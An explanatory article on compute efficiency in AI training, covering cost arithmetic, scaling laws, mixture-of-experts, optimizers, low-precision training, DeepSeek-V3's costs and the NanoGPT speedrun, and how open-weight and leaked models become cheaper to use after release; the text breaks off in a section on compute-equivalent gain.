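# Compute efficiency in AI training, and why open-weight and leaked models become cheaper to use after release

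## What it costs to train and run a model

Compute efficiency in AI training is the performance a developer gets for each dollar spent on training computation. It has risen steeply. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). In a separate trend, after a developer publishes a model's weights or someone leaks them, other people usually find ways within weeks to run the model on less hardware, adapt it cheaply or imitate it with a smaller one. Both trends make a given capability available to more people, but they work through different mechanisms, and evidence of one is often mistaken for evidence of the other.

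### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The weights are the values the parameters take in training, and anyone who has the weights file can run the model and change it. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The web text used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

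Compute is the arithmetic a computer does to train or run a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Chip makers give their chips' speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

Two rules of thumb connect these quantities. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. That is the cost of inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. As *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a model for writing code, explains, the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, because it computes gradients for the weights and also for the inputs to each layer. The total is 6N FLOP per token, and for a training run on D tokens:

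- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- inference compute ≈ 2 × N for each token

The rule closely reproduces published figures. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.8 × 10²⁵. Meta may have calculated its figure with the same rule, so the match is stronger evidence that the rule is a shared convention than that it accurately measures the computation the chips performed.

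The rule leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to the tokens before it. In training, attention takes about 6 × S × d × L operations per token, where S is the length of the text in tokens, d the width of the model and L the number of layers. For a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, which has roughly 64 billion parameters, attention adds 8% to the rule's estimate at a length of 8,192 tokens. At 131,072 tokens, it takes more compute than everything the rule counts. Most training happens on short texts, so 6ND is a fair estimate for training, but 2N is too low when a user gives a model whole books.

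For a mixture-of-experts model, both rules for estimating compute use only the number of parameters active for each token. Each layer in this design contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Beam, the first open-weight model from the company Reflection, has 256 experts in most layers and uses eight at a time. It has 501.3 billion parameters in total, of which 23.4 billion are active for any one token, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Using the total number of parameters instead would make the estimate of Beam's training compute 21 times too high. Memory requirements do depend on the total, because the chips must hold every expert in case the router picks it.

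### A worked example

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The middle model in the Llama 3 family is about this size.

To turn this into chip time, one needs a speed. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) from 2022, has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. No training run sustains the peak, because chips wait for data and for one another. The share that a run does achieve is its utilisation, and published values vary a good deal:

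- *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% on H100s.
- *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) works out 49% for the largest model in Meta's first LLaMA family, on the older A100.
- *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports 39–42% on GH200s, for small models.
- Reflection reached only 21% with Beam, on newer GB300s.

An H100 running at 40% of its peak throughput performs 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the example training run takes 4.4 million GPU-hours. A cluster of 6,000 chips would finish it in about a month.

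The price of a GPU-hour is the least stable number in the calculation. In mid-October 2026, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which does not identify its two price series. The run costs $12 million at $2.74 and $20 million at $4.50, the on-demand rate that the cloud company Nebius has charged since 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). Utilisation matters as much as price. At $2.74 an hour, the run costs $8.7 million with 56% utilisation and $23 million with 21%. An estimate more exact than $10 million to $20 million would therefore not be justified. That range covers one successful run and excludes salaries, data, failed attempts and the many small experiments that precede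 a large run.

The estimate also leaves out everything after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, increasingly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success. Pretraining Beam took just under four weeks on 6,144 chips, while its main reinforcement-learning run took four weeks on about 10,500 chips of the same type, or at least 1.7 times as many chip-hours. Reflection believes this run is among the largest by any open developer, so Beam is probably at the high end. Still, for models of this kind, applying 6ND to the pretraining tokens alone can miss more than half of the training cost.

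Running the finished model is cheap by comparison. Each token needs 2 × 70 billion = 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A million tokens would take the equivalent of one H100 running for six minutes at 40% utilisation, which costs about 27 cents at $2.74 an hour. Utilisation is often much lower during text generation because the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, so 27 cents is a lower bound.

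A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, needs 140 gigabytes of memory to hold them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least two, and the text being processed takes up additional memory. Home graphics cards have far less memory than the weights require.

The table below applies the same arithmetic to several real models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives the training figures for GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) and Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022), and *UberWeb* (2026) gives the figure for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The training compute for LLaMA and Beam is calculated as 6ND from their published sizes.

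| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | FLOP per token, running | Weights at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10¹¹ | 350 GB |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.6 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 140 GB |
| LLaMA 65B | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 130 GB |
| Worked example | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 140 GB |
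| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.1 × 10¹¹ | 810 GB |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 16 GB |
| Beam | 501 billion (23.4 billion active) | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 × 10¹⁰ | 1,003 GB |

Training compute, arithmetic per token and memory do not always increase together. Chinchilla and the worked example need the same amount of arithmetic per token, though the worked example takes eleven times as much compute to train. Beam needs a third as much arithmetic per token as either of them, but seven times as much memory. Qwen3-8B took three times as much compute to train as Chinchilla, but needs about a ninth as much arithmetic per token.

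Developers choose such lopsided designs on purpose. Training takes 6ND operations and running takes 2N per token, so at equal utilisation the total cost of running a model overtakes the cost of training it once users have put three times the training tokens through it, or 45 trillion in the worked example. A developer who expects that much use benefits from choosing a smaller N and paying for a larger D. Meta did this with the smaller Llama 3 models, which it trained for much longer than would have been optimal for training compute alone, and found that they outperformed compute-optimal models with the same running cost.

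### Scaling laws

To predict how good a model will be, researchers use scaling laws, which are curves fitted to many training runs of different sizes. Researchers measure performance by the loss, a score for how badly the model predicts the next token. A loss of 2, in the usual units, means that the model gave the actual next token a geometric average probability of about 14%.

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of training compute. In their fit, with the best choice of model size, loss is proportional to C to the power −0.050, where C is training compute. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by only 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Because loss falls so slowly with compute, small improvements in method are valuable. A technique that cuts the loss by 5% at equal compute lowers it as much as using 2.8 times the compute would.

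The curve cannot fall for ever. Text is partly unpredictable, and even a perfect model would sometimes guess wrong. Kaplan and colleagues noted that performance must flatten out before the loss reaches zero, although their formula had no term for it. Hoffmann and colleagues, who built Chinchilla, added one in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the floor on the loss. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes it as the loss of an ideal model, which should equal the entropy of the text. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grow. Reflection fitted the simpler form L = aC^b + c, with b negative and c as the floor, and reports that Beam's loss matched the prediction from smaller runs, over four orders of magnitude in compute.

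The constants in such formulas depend on the data and conventions used to derive them. Even the definition of N varies. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted them. Loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Pilz and colleagues therefore use "performance" only for direct measures such as loss, and "capabilities" for the real-world problems a model can solve. Capabilities may appear abruptly even though performance rises smoothly.

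### From dollars to performance

Pilz and colleagues join the two halves of the calculation in one expression. Let i be the money spent on training compute. Hardware price-performance, f_h, turns dollars into operations. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, turns operations into performance. Then

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

and compute efficiency is the two functions taken together. In the worked example, f_h yields about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar and so turns $12 million into 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The scaling law for the chosen method, which is f_a, gives the loss that this compute buys. Better chips or lower rents improve f_h. Better architectures, data and training methods improve f_a. Utilisation goes with f_h here, because 6ND counts only operations that contribute to the model.

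Pilz and colleagues assume that both functions improve over time, and infer an access effect (a given performance costs less, so more actors can reach it) and a performance effect (a given budget buys more performance). The assumption is sound over years, but f_h can get worse over months. The price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026 because demand exceeded supply, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). A developer who rented the same chips on such a contract in March therefore got 28% fewer operations per dollar than in October, regardless of any change in algorithms.

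"Compute efficiency" also has a narrower meaning. To test a change in method, Reflection trains a model with the change, uses the baseline curve to find how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the same loss, and divides that by the compute used to train the new model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* calls this ratio compute efficiency and treats differences below 5% as noise. The ratio doesn't include prices, so it describes only f_a. Other researchers call it a compute-equivalent gain, which is the clearer name.

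### Open-weight, leaked and closed models

The formula gives the performance an actor can reach by training a model. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that people also gain capabilities by using models that someone else paid to train, and the terms of access depend on who holds the weights.

A closed model stays on its developer's computers or those of a licensed host. Outsiders send text to it and receive text back, and some services also let them fine-tune a copy that they can't download. The developer can charge for use, refuse requests and withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for download, with or without the training code and data. Anyone with a computer that has enough memory can then run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A licence may still forbid some uses, but it cannot technically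 prevent them.

A leaked model is one whose weights became public without the developer's permission. The first LLaMA models, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers, leaked in 2023. A leak gives outsiders the same technical access as an open release, but without a licence or any help from the developer. If a state or a competitor steals a model and keeps the weights private, it gains the model's capabilities, but the public can't use or improve the model.

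When a model's weights are openly released or leaked, only the developer has to pay for training. Training LLaMA 65B took about three weeks on 2,048 A100s, or about a million GPU-hours. Someone who downloaded the model needed 130 gigabytes of storage and machines to run it on.

### Four meanings of "more efficient"

When people say a model "became more efficient" after release, they may mean that the same weights now run more cheaply. Engineers can achieve this without repeating the training, by writing faster software or storing each weight with fewer bits (quantization). At four bits a weight, the 70-billion-parameter model shrinks from 140 gigabytes to 35.

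They may also mean that the same weights have become cheaper to adapt. Fine-tuning is further training on a small dataset, so the 6ND rule applies with a much smaller D. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/150,000 of the compute used in the original run. That is about 30 H100-hours, or $80 on the assumptions above. Training needs more memory than running the model, however, so it requires several chips at once.

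In other cases, a smaller model is trained on the original's outputs to imitate it, which is called distillation. An imitator with 8 billion parameters needs about a ninth of the original's arithmetic to produce each token and fits in 16 gigabytes of memory. It has its own weights, and testing is needed to show how much of the original's ability it has acquired.

Finally, a new model may match an older one's performance with less training. Pilz and colleagues cite GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in cloud compute to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price. Mosaic's claim concerned a different model, trained with later methods and hardware, so GPT-3 itself did not become cheaper to run or adapt as a result.

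Only cheaper running and cheaper adaptation apply to the released model itself. Distillation and cheaper retraining produce other models, and neither strictly depends on public weights. A developer can distill a closed model by training on text bought through its service, and one who trains from scratch needs no access to the old model. Any of the four could lower the price of "GPT-3-level" output, and the cause cannot be identified from the price alone.

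## How training is made cheaper

A developer can reach a given performance for less money by using fewer operations, which raises algorithmic efficiency, or by getting more operations per second from the same chips, which raises hardware price-performance. A run at 40% of a chip's peak speed can become at most 2.5 times faster, unless the developer changes the number format or the chip. Nobody has found a comparable limit on how few operations a given performance requires.

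### Balancing parameters and data

Since training compute is 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that model size mattered more. For a tenfold increase in compute, they recommended making the model about 5.4 times as large and using only 1.9 times as much text. GPT-3, also released in 2020, was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

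Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the exercise in 2022 with over 400 models and got a different result. They found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as many of each. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as many tokens. It beat Gopher on most benchmarks and needed a quarter of the compute to run.

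The correction follows from the loss formula in the last section, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. For a fixed product of N and D, the loss is lowest where

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At the best model size N for a given amount of compute C, moving a little compute from data to size lowers the second term of the formula by as much as it raises the third. This best size grows as C to the power β/(α+β). Hoffmann and colleagues' fit has α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which makes the exponent 0.45, close to an even split between model size and data.

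With the same constants, GPT-3's limited size adds about 0.06 to its loss above the floor, and its limited data adds 0.25. The formula implies that a model of 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens would have reached the same loss with a third of the compute. The factor of three is sensitive to the constants, which were fitted to DeepMind's text rather than OpenAI's, but the smaller model would clearly have needed less compute. The saving comes entirely from performing fewer operations and requires no new software or hardware.

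Kaplan and colleagues' error shows how small experiments can mislead. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step and should fall towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, so the losses they recorded partway through a run were higher than if the schedule had been set to end there. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* instead attributes much of the gap between the two results to the embedding parameters that Kaplan and colleagues left out, which make up a large share of a small model but very little of a large one.

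### Mixture of experts

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives its size as 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The model has 61 layers, and 58 of them each contain one shared expert that every token uses and 256 others, from which a router picks eight for each token.

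*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts the parameters layer by layer and shows that the saving comes from the experts, because each token uses only nine of the 257 in a layer. The attention part of the layer, which every token uses, has 187 million parameters. The experts have 44 million each, or 11.3 billion in total, and the nine that a token uses have 396 million. A token therefore uses about 0.58 billion of the layer's 11.5 billion parameters, or 5%. Across all the layers and the output step, it uses roughly 37 billion.

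Most published comparisons up to early 2024 found that this design cuts training compute by a factor of four to seven, compared with an ordinary "dense" model of equal performance. Some researchers found that the saving shrank as models grew. The ratio 671/37, about 18, overstates the saving because a dense model with 671 billion parameters would perform better than DeepSeek-V3.

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. The chips running those experts fall behind while the others sit idle, so doing fewer operations doesn't save time. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustable bonus to each expert's score when selecting experts, but uses the original scores to weight their outputs. After every training step, it lowers the bonus of overloaded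 experts by 0.001 and raises that of underused ones by the same amount. DeepSeek reports better performance than with penalties alone, although it kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance.

### Optimizers

The backward pass yields a gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Adam has been the standard optimizer since the mid-2010s. For every weight, it keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Weights with small gradients therefore move about as far as weights with large ones. For the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek's V3 model, the two averages would take up 5.4 terabytes of memory at 32 bits each. DeepSeek trained V3 with AdamW, a close variant of Adam, and stored the averages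 at 16 bits, which halved the memory without any visible loss of performance.

Muon, from 2024, handles each weight matrix as a whole. A gradient matrix G can be written as U S Vᵀ, where U and V hold directions and S holds the strength of each. Usually a few directions are much stronger than the rest. Muon replaces G with approximately U Vᵀ, so all directions get about the same strength and the model also learns from the weak ones. Computing U and V exactly would be too slow. Muon instead scales the matrix down and repeats the following step five times:

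X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. The strengths end up between about 0.68 and 1.13 instead of exactly 1, which turns out to matter little.

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024) reports that in small training runs, models trained with the Muon optimizer learned about 1.5 times as much per token as models trained with Adam. At that rate, a model needs about a third fewer tokens, and so about a third fewer operations, to reach the same performance. In these runs, Muon also used less memory than Adam and added under 2% to the running time.

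For a square matrix of width m, the five steps take about 30m³ operations, while training that matrix on a batch of B tokens takes 6m²B, so Muon's overhead is about 5m/B. This is 0.7% for a width of 768 and the half a million tokens per batch that Jordan and colleagues used at one stage. With DeepSeek-V3's width of 7,168 and its largest batches of 63 million tokens, it would be below 0.1%. Muon's extra arithmetic is therefore not an obstacle in large training runs, though spreading it across thousands of chips takes engineering work.

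### Filtered and synthetic data

Better data lets a model reach the same performance with fewer tokens, and so with fewer operations. DataComp-LM, a 2024 benchmark, measures this by keeping the model and training method fixed while researchers vary the dataset. Its organisers built their best dataset by removing duplicate web documents, then keeping roughly the tenth that a small classifier scored highest for clear, explanatory text. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens from this dataset performed about as well as Llama 3 8B on a broad set of tests, but took 6.6 times less compute to train.

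Measured savings from better training text can also reflect other factors. The essay *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, on small-scale training up to 2026, looks at attempts to reproduce GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. The programmer Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to passages, with under 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages filtered for educational value. The original probably took about 100 billion. But OpenAI had trained on the same text many times, while Karpathy used fresh text throughout, and the essay's guess is that quality alone accounts for a factor of two to four in the period studied. FineWeb-Edu may also happen to resemble HellaSwag, so the saving may not hold on other benchmarks.

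Synthetic data is text that a model writes, for example by rephrasing web pages or working through problems step by step. Developers use it where good human text is scarce. The 6ND rule leaves out the compute needed to produce it. Writing a trillion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model takes 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, almost three times what it takes to train an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Synthetic data saves compute only if the developer uses the text for several models or if it is much better than the text it replaces.

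### Lower-precision arithmetic

Chips multiply numbers faster when the numbers have fewer bits. The H100 and similar chips can in theory do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers (FP8) as with 16-bit ones. Training still needs the same number of operations, but they take less time, and each number needs less memory and network traffic.

FP8 makes accuracy harder to maintain. The format DeepSeek chose has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits, so it can represent only a narrow range of values, and those imprecisely. Software normally multiplies a whole matrix by one scaling factor to fit it into that range, so a single very large value pushes all the others towards zero. DeepSeek instead gave each group of 128 activations (the intermediate values inside the model) and each block of 128 by 128 weights its own scaling factor, so an outlier reduces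 accuracy only within its own group or block.

DeepSeek also found that its chips kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up many products. In a test with sums of 4,096 terms, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. Its software therefore moves the partial sum into a 32-bit register after every 128 terms. The master copy of the weights and the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention, the router and the output step, stay at 16 or 32 bits.

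To check the method, DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens and compared the results with 16-bit training. The loss differed by less than 0.25%. On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, a loss 0.25% higher corresponds to about 5% less training compute, so even the worst case would offset only a small part of the gain from a possible doubling of speed.

Some developers now use 4-bit number formats. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes FP4 quantization-aware training, in which the software simulates 4-bit rounding while the model learns, so that the finished model tolerates it. DeepSeek applies this after pretraining, so it is not evidence that a developer can do a whole pretraining run in four bits.

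### Attention kernels

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU. Attention needs an efficient kernel because a simple one spends most of its time moving data between the GPU's small, fast on-chip memory and its larger, slower memory off the chip. The simple kernel computes a score for every pair of tokens and writes the table of scores to the slow memory. It then reads the table back to turn the scores into proportions, writes those to the slow memory, and reads them again to compute the output. For a text of 8,192 tokens, the table has 67 million entries and takes up 134 megabytes at 16 bits per entry, and each layer needs dozens of such tables.

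FlashAttention, from 2022, computes attention without writing out the full table of scores. It loads a block of tokens into the fast memory, computes their scores, adds their contribution to the result and discards the scores. Turning scores into proportions requires the sum over all tokens, which isn't known until the end, so the kernel keeps a running maximum and a running sum and rescales the earlier result whenever a new block changes them. The result is the same as the simple version's, apart from rounding. During the backward pass the kernel computes the scores again, so it does slightly more arithmetic than the simple version but still finishes sooner.

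Other changes to attention do reduce the arithmetic, by skipping some pairs of tokens. In sliding-window attention, for instance, each token attends only to tokens within a fixed distance before it. The model may then miss something earlier in the text, a risk that FlashAttention does not add.

### What DeepSeek-V3 saved

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. The 6ND rule gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for this training. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, a little under two months. Extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and later training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million.

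*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives 30.84 million H100-hours for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. That is 11 times what DeepSeek used, for a model that DeepSeek's own tests rank below V3. Meta's model also took 11.5 times as many operations, so both runs achieved about 340 trillion counted operations per second on each chip. V3 took fewer GPU-hours almost entirely because it needed fewer operations, and it needed fewer operations almost entirely because it activates 37 billion parameters instead of 405 billion. It is impossible to tell from this comparison how much of V3's performance came from better data.

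That does not make the work on speed superfluous. With experts spread over many machines, every token has to travel to its experts and back, and DeepSeek found that its chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing. Had they done one after the other, the run could have taken up to twice as long. DeepSeek kept the chips busy with several measures:

- Each token may use experts on at most four machines, because the links between machines are about a third as fast as those within one.
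- A schedule called DualPipe runs the forward pass of one batch alongside the backward pass of another, so that one computes while the other communicates.
- DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data.
- Lower-precision numbers reduced the amount of data to move.

DualPipe also shortens the time that chips spend waiting for one another. DeepSeek divided the model's layers among 16 groups of chips that work in sequence, so the last groups are idle until the first batch reaches them. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, and half of that time is spent computing gradients for the weights, DeepSeek's formulas give idle time equal to 45 forward passes per step for the standard schedule and 14 for DualPipe. However, DualPipe requires keeping a second copy of the parameters in memory.

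V3's pretraining ran at about 35% utilisation measured against the H800's 16-bit peak, which equals the H100's, and about 17% measured against its 8-bit peak. So DeepSeek did not get the full doubling of speed that FP8 allows in theory. Its engineering mostly made up for slow connections between chips and for the traffic that mixture of experts creates, and brought its speed per chip up to Meta's.

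V3 also uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the data stored for each earlier token from 32,768 numbers per layer to 576. This mainly helps when running the model rather than training it. Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict the token after next as well as the next one, so it learns more from each piece of text. DeepSeek observed higher benchmark scores with this method, and the extra module it uses can be removed after training.

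### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek estimated the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. At the average H100 rental price in October 2026, $2.74 per hour, the same hours would cost $7.6 million. According to DeepSeek's report, the estimate covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes staff costs, and the report's cost table has no entry for DeepSeek-R1, the model whose reasoning V3 was trained to imitate in its later training.

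The trial runs can be expensive. DeepSeek-V2, the previous model, has 21 billion active parameters. At V3's speed, training a model like it on a trillion tokens takes about 100,000 GPU-hours, or $200,000. Comparing FP8 with 16-bit arithmetic at that size takes two such runs. DeepSeek doesn't disclose how many such experiments it ran.

The $5.6 million is therefore a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the run with the recipe and data already in hand, but it is far too low an estimate of what DeepSeek spent to produce the model. Because DeepSeek published much of the recipe, later developers can skip many of the experiments, which makes it easier for capabilities to spread.

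### A laboratory's changes in 2026

*DeepSeek-V4*, published in June 2026, describes a model that keeps parts of V3's design but uses Muon, an optimizer invented in 2024 for very small models. The model also changes how information passes from layer to layer. A method called manifold-constrained hyper-connections carries the information in several parallel channels and restricts how they mix, to keep training stable.

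The largest change is to attention, because DeepSeek designed V4 for texts of up to a million tokens. In the 80-layer example from the last section, attention at that length would take about ten times as much compute as everything the 6ND rule covers. Faster kernels can't make up for that much extra compute. V4 combines two new types of attention, compressed sparse attention and heavily compressed attention, in which tokens attend to a shortened version of the earlier text. This saves operations mainly on long texts, so it does little to reduce the compute needed for most pretraining.

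### The NanoGPT speedrun

AI labs rarely publish how much each change contributed. A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun provides this information for a very small model. Contestants compete to train a language model on eight H100s to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, in the shortest time. They may change the model and the training method but not the data. Every record comes with its code, which the next contestant can build on.

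The starting point was Karpathy's May 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), which took 45 minutes. The record time fell to 3 minutes by February 2025 and to 86 seconds by March 2026, 31 times faster than Karpathy's run. It has fallen further since. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) counts 91 recorded steps by November, up from 76 in March.

Of the first 20 improvements, which Jordan and colleagues list, five cut the time by more than 20%:

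| Date | Change | Minutes before and after | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Tuned learning rate, rotary embeddings | 45 → 31.4 | 30% |
| October 2024 | Muon | 31.4 → 24.9 | 21% |
| October 2024 | Newer architecture (ReLU², QK-norm and others) | 22.3 → 15.2 | 32% |
| November 2024 | Extra connections between layers, capped outputs | 10.8 → 8.2 | 24% |
| November 2024 | FlexAttention with longer texts | 7.2 → 5.03 | 30% |

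Rotary embeddings encode each token's position. ReLU² is a simple function inside each layer, and QK-norm keeps attention scores from growing too large. FlexAttention is a tool for writing fast attention kernels that skip unwanted pairs of tokens. Together, the five changes made training five times faster, and the other 15 sped it up by another factor of three.

Later records came from many small savings. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes and roughly estimates the time saved by each, with none above four seconds. Changes to the model and the training method saved 19 seconds altogether, and engineering saved nine. Zanolini and Le calculate that a prize fund paid out per second saved would give the first ten steps 85% of the money, but one based on the logarithm of the time, which rewards proportional savings, would give them only 43%, leaving more for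 later steps.

Most of the progress came from using fewer operations. Between the 45-minute baseline and the 3-minute record, the number of training tokens fell from 10 billion to 0.73 billion, a factor of 13.7, while the time fell by a factor of 15. That leaves a factor of 1.1 for everything else. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* also estimates a factor of 1.1 for gains in speed alone over the contest up to 2026, though it uses operation counts that AI models estimated from the records. Engineering may have contributed more than this suggests, since some of the new methods required more computation per token and faster code offset the extra time. The baseline also included FlashAttention and other fast kernels from the start, so it already had the easiest gains in speed.

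### Why small gains may not carry over

The baseline run took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3 took more than 400,000 times as much. A method that helps at the smaller scale may have no effect at the larger one, or may make results worse.

Some evidence suggests that the contest's gains carry over to models ten times larger. Jordan and colleagues scaled up their version of 18 October 2024 to 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, while Karpathy's reproduction cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. At 124 million parameters, that day's records were about 3.5 times faster than the baseline. The two measures differ, but they suggest that most of the gain carried over. In January 2026 Karpathy reported that he could beat GPT-2's overall score for about $73, where OpenAI had paid roughly $43,000 in 2019 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Many of the latest improvements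 came from the speedrun, though cheaper hardware accounts for roughly a factor of ten in the fall in cost.

There are good reasons to doubt that the tricks work beyond that size. Jordan and colleagues expect some to fail, especially those that impose extra structure on the model, such as capping its outputs. Others are settings tuned to one model size. The contest is also judged by one measure of loss on one collection of text, which contestants have optimised for through dozens of records. Its eight GPUs fit in one machine, so contestants don't have to manage the traffic between machines that took up so much of DeepSeek's effort.

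Luck may account for some of the smallest steps, because two runs of the same code give slightly different losses. Zanolini and Le used a small model to test a check that compares one run of the old code with one run of the new. In 8 of 20 trials, the check accepted a change that only renamed a variable. The speedrun's rules are stricter, since contestants must show statistically that their average loss meets the target, but contestants still choose how many runs to make and which logs to submit.

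Small experiments can also miss methods that help only at large scale, which Josephson calls compute-dependent. His example is multi-query attention, which saves memory. It seemed to offer little when researchers tested it on small models in 2019, but became important once memory was the bottleneck. He estimates the gain from the transformer, the architecture behind all the language models discussed here, at 10 to 50 times at large scale, and argues that compute-dependent methods account for nearly all historical progress. In his team's tests, three methods that work at any size (layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention) together gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5.

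Those tests used a model of only 165 million parameters, so the claim about large scale rests on published results, not his own measurements. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* agrees that a few methods gain enormously from scale but finds that the vast majority do not. Its author had measured the effect of scale directly in earlier research.

Muon came from a contest on eight chips and was later used in a leading laboratory's models. To find out whether a method will work in such models, someone has to test it at several sizes, as DeepSeek did with FP8 and Reflection did with Beam. Josephson notes that leading laboratories now consider experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s small. Few outsiders can pay for such experiments, so it is easier for outsiders to discover a good method than to establish that it works at scale.

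## How fast training efficiency improves, and for whom

The compute needed to reach a given result falls over time. Estimates of the rate range from less than 2× to about 60× a year. Some of that spread is noise from small datasets. The rest arises because researchers measure different things, such as how well models predict text or how they score on tests. The gains they find may also depend on the size of the training run.

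### Compute-equivalent gain

Reflection's test, described earlier, measures a new method's compute-equivalent gain, f(C). If the old method reaches a result with compute C, the new one needs C/f(C). For example, if f(C) is 4 at 10²² FLOP, the new method needs 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

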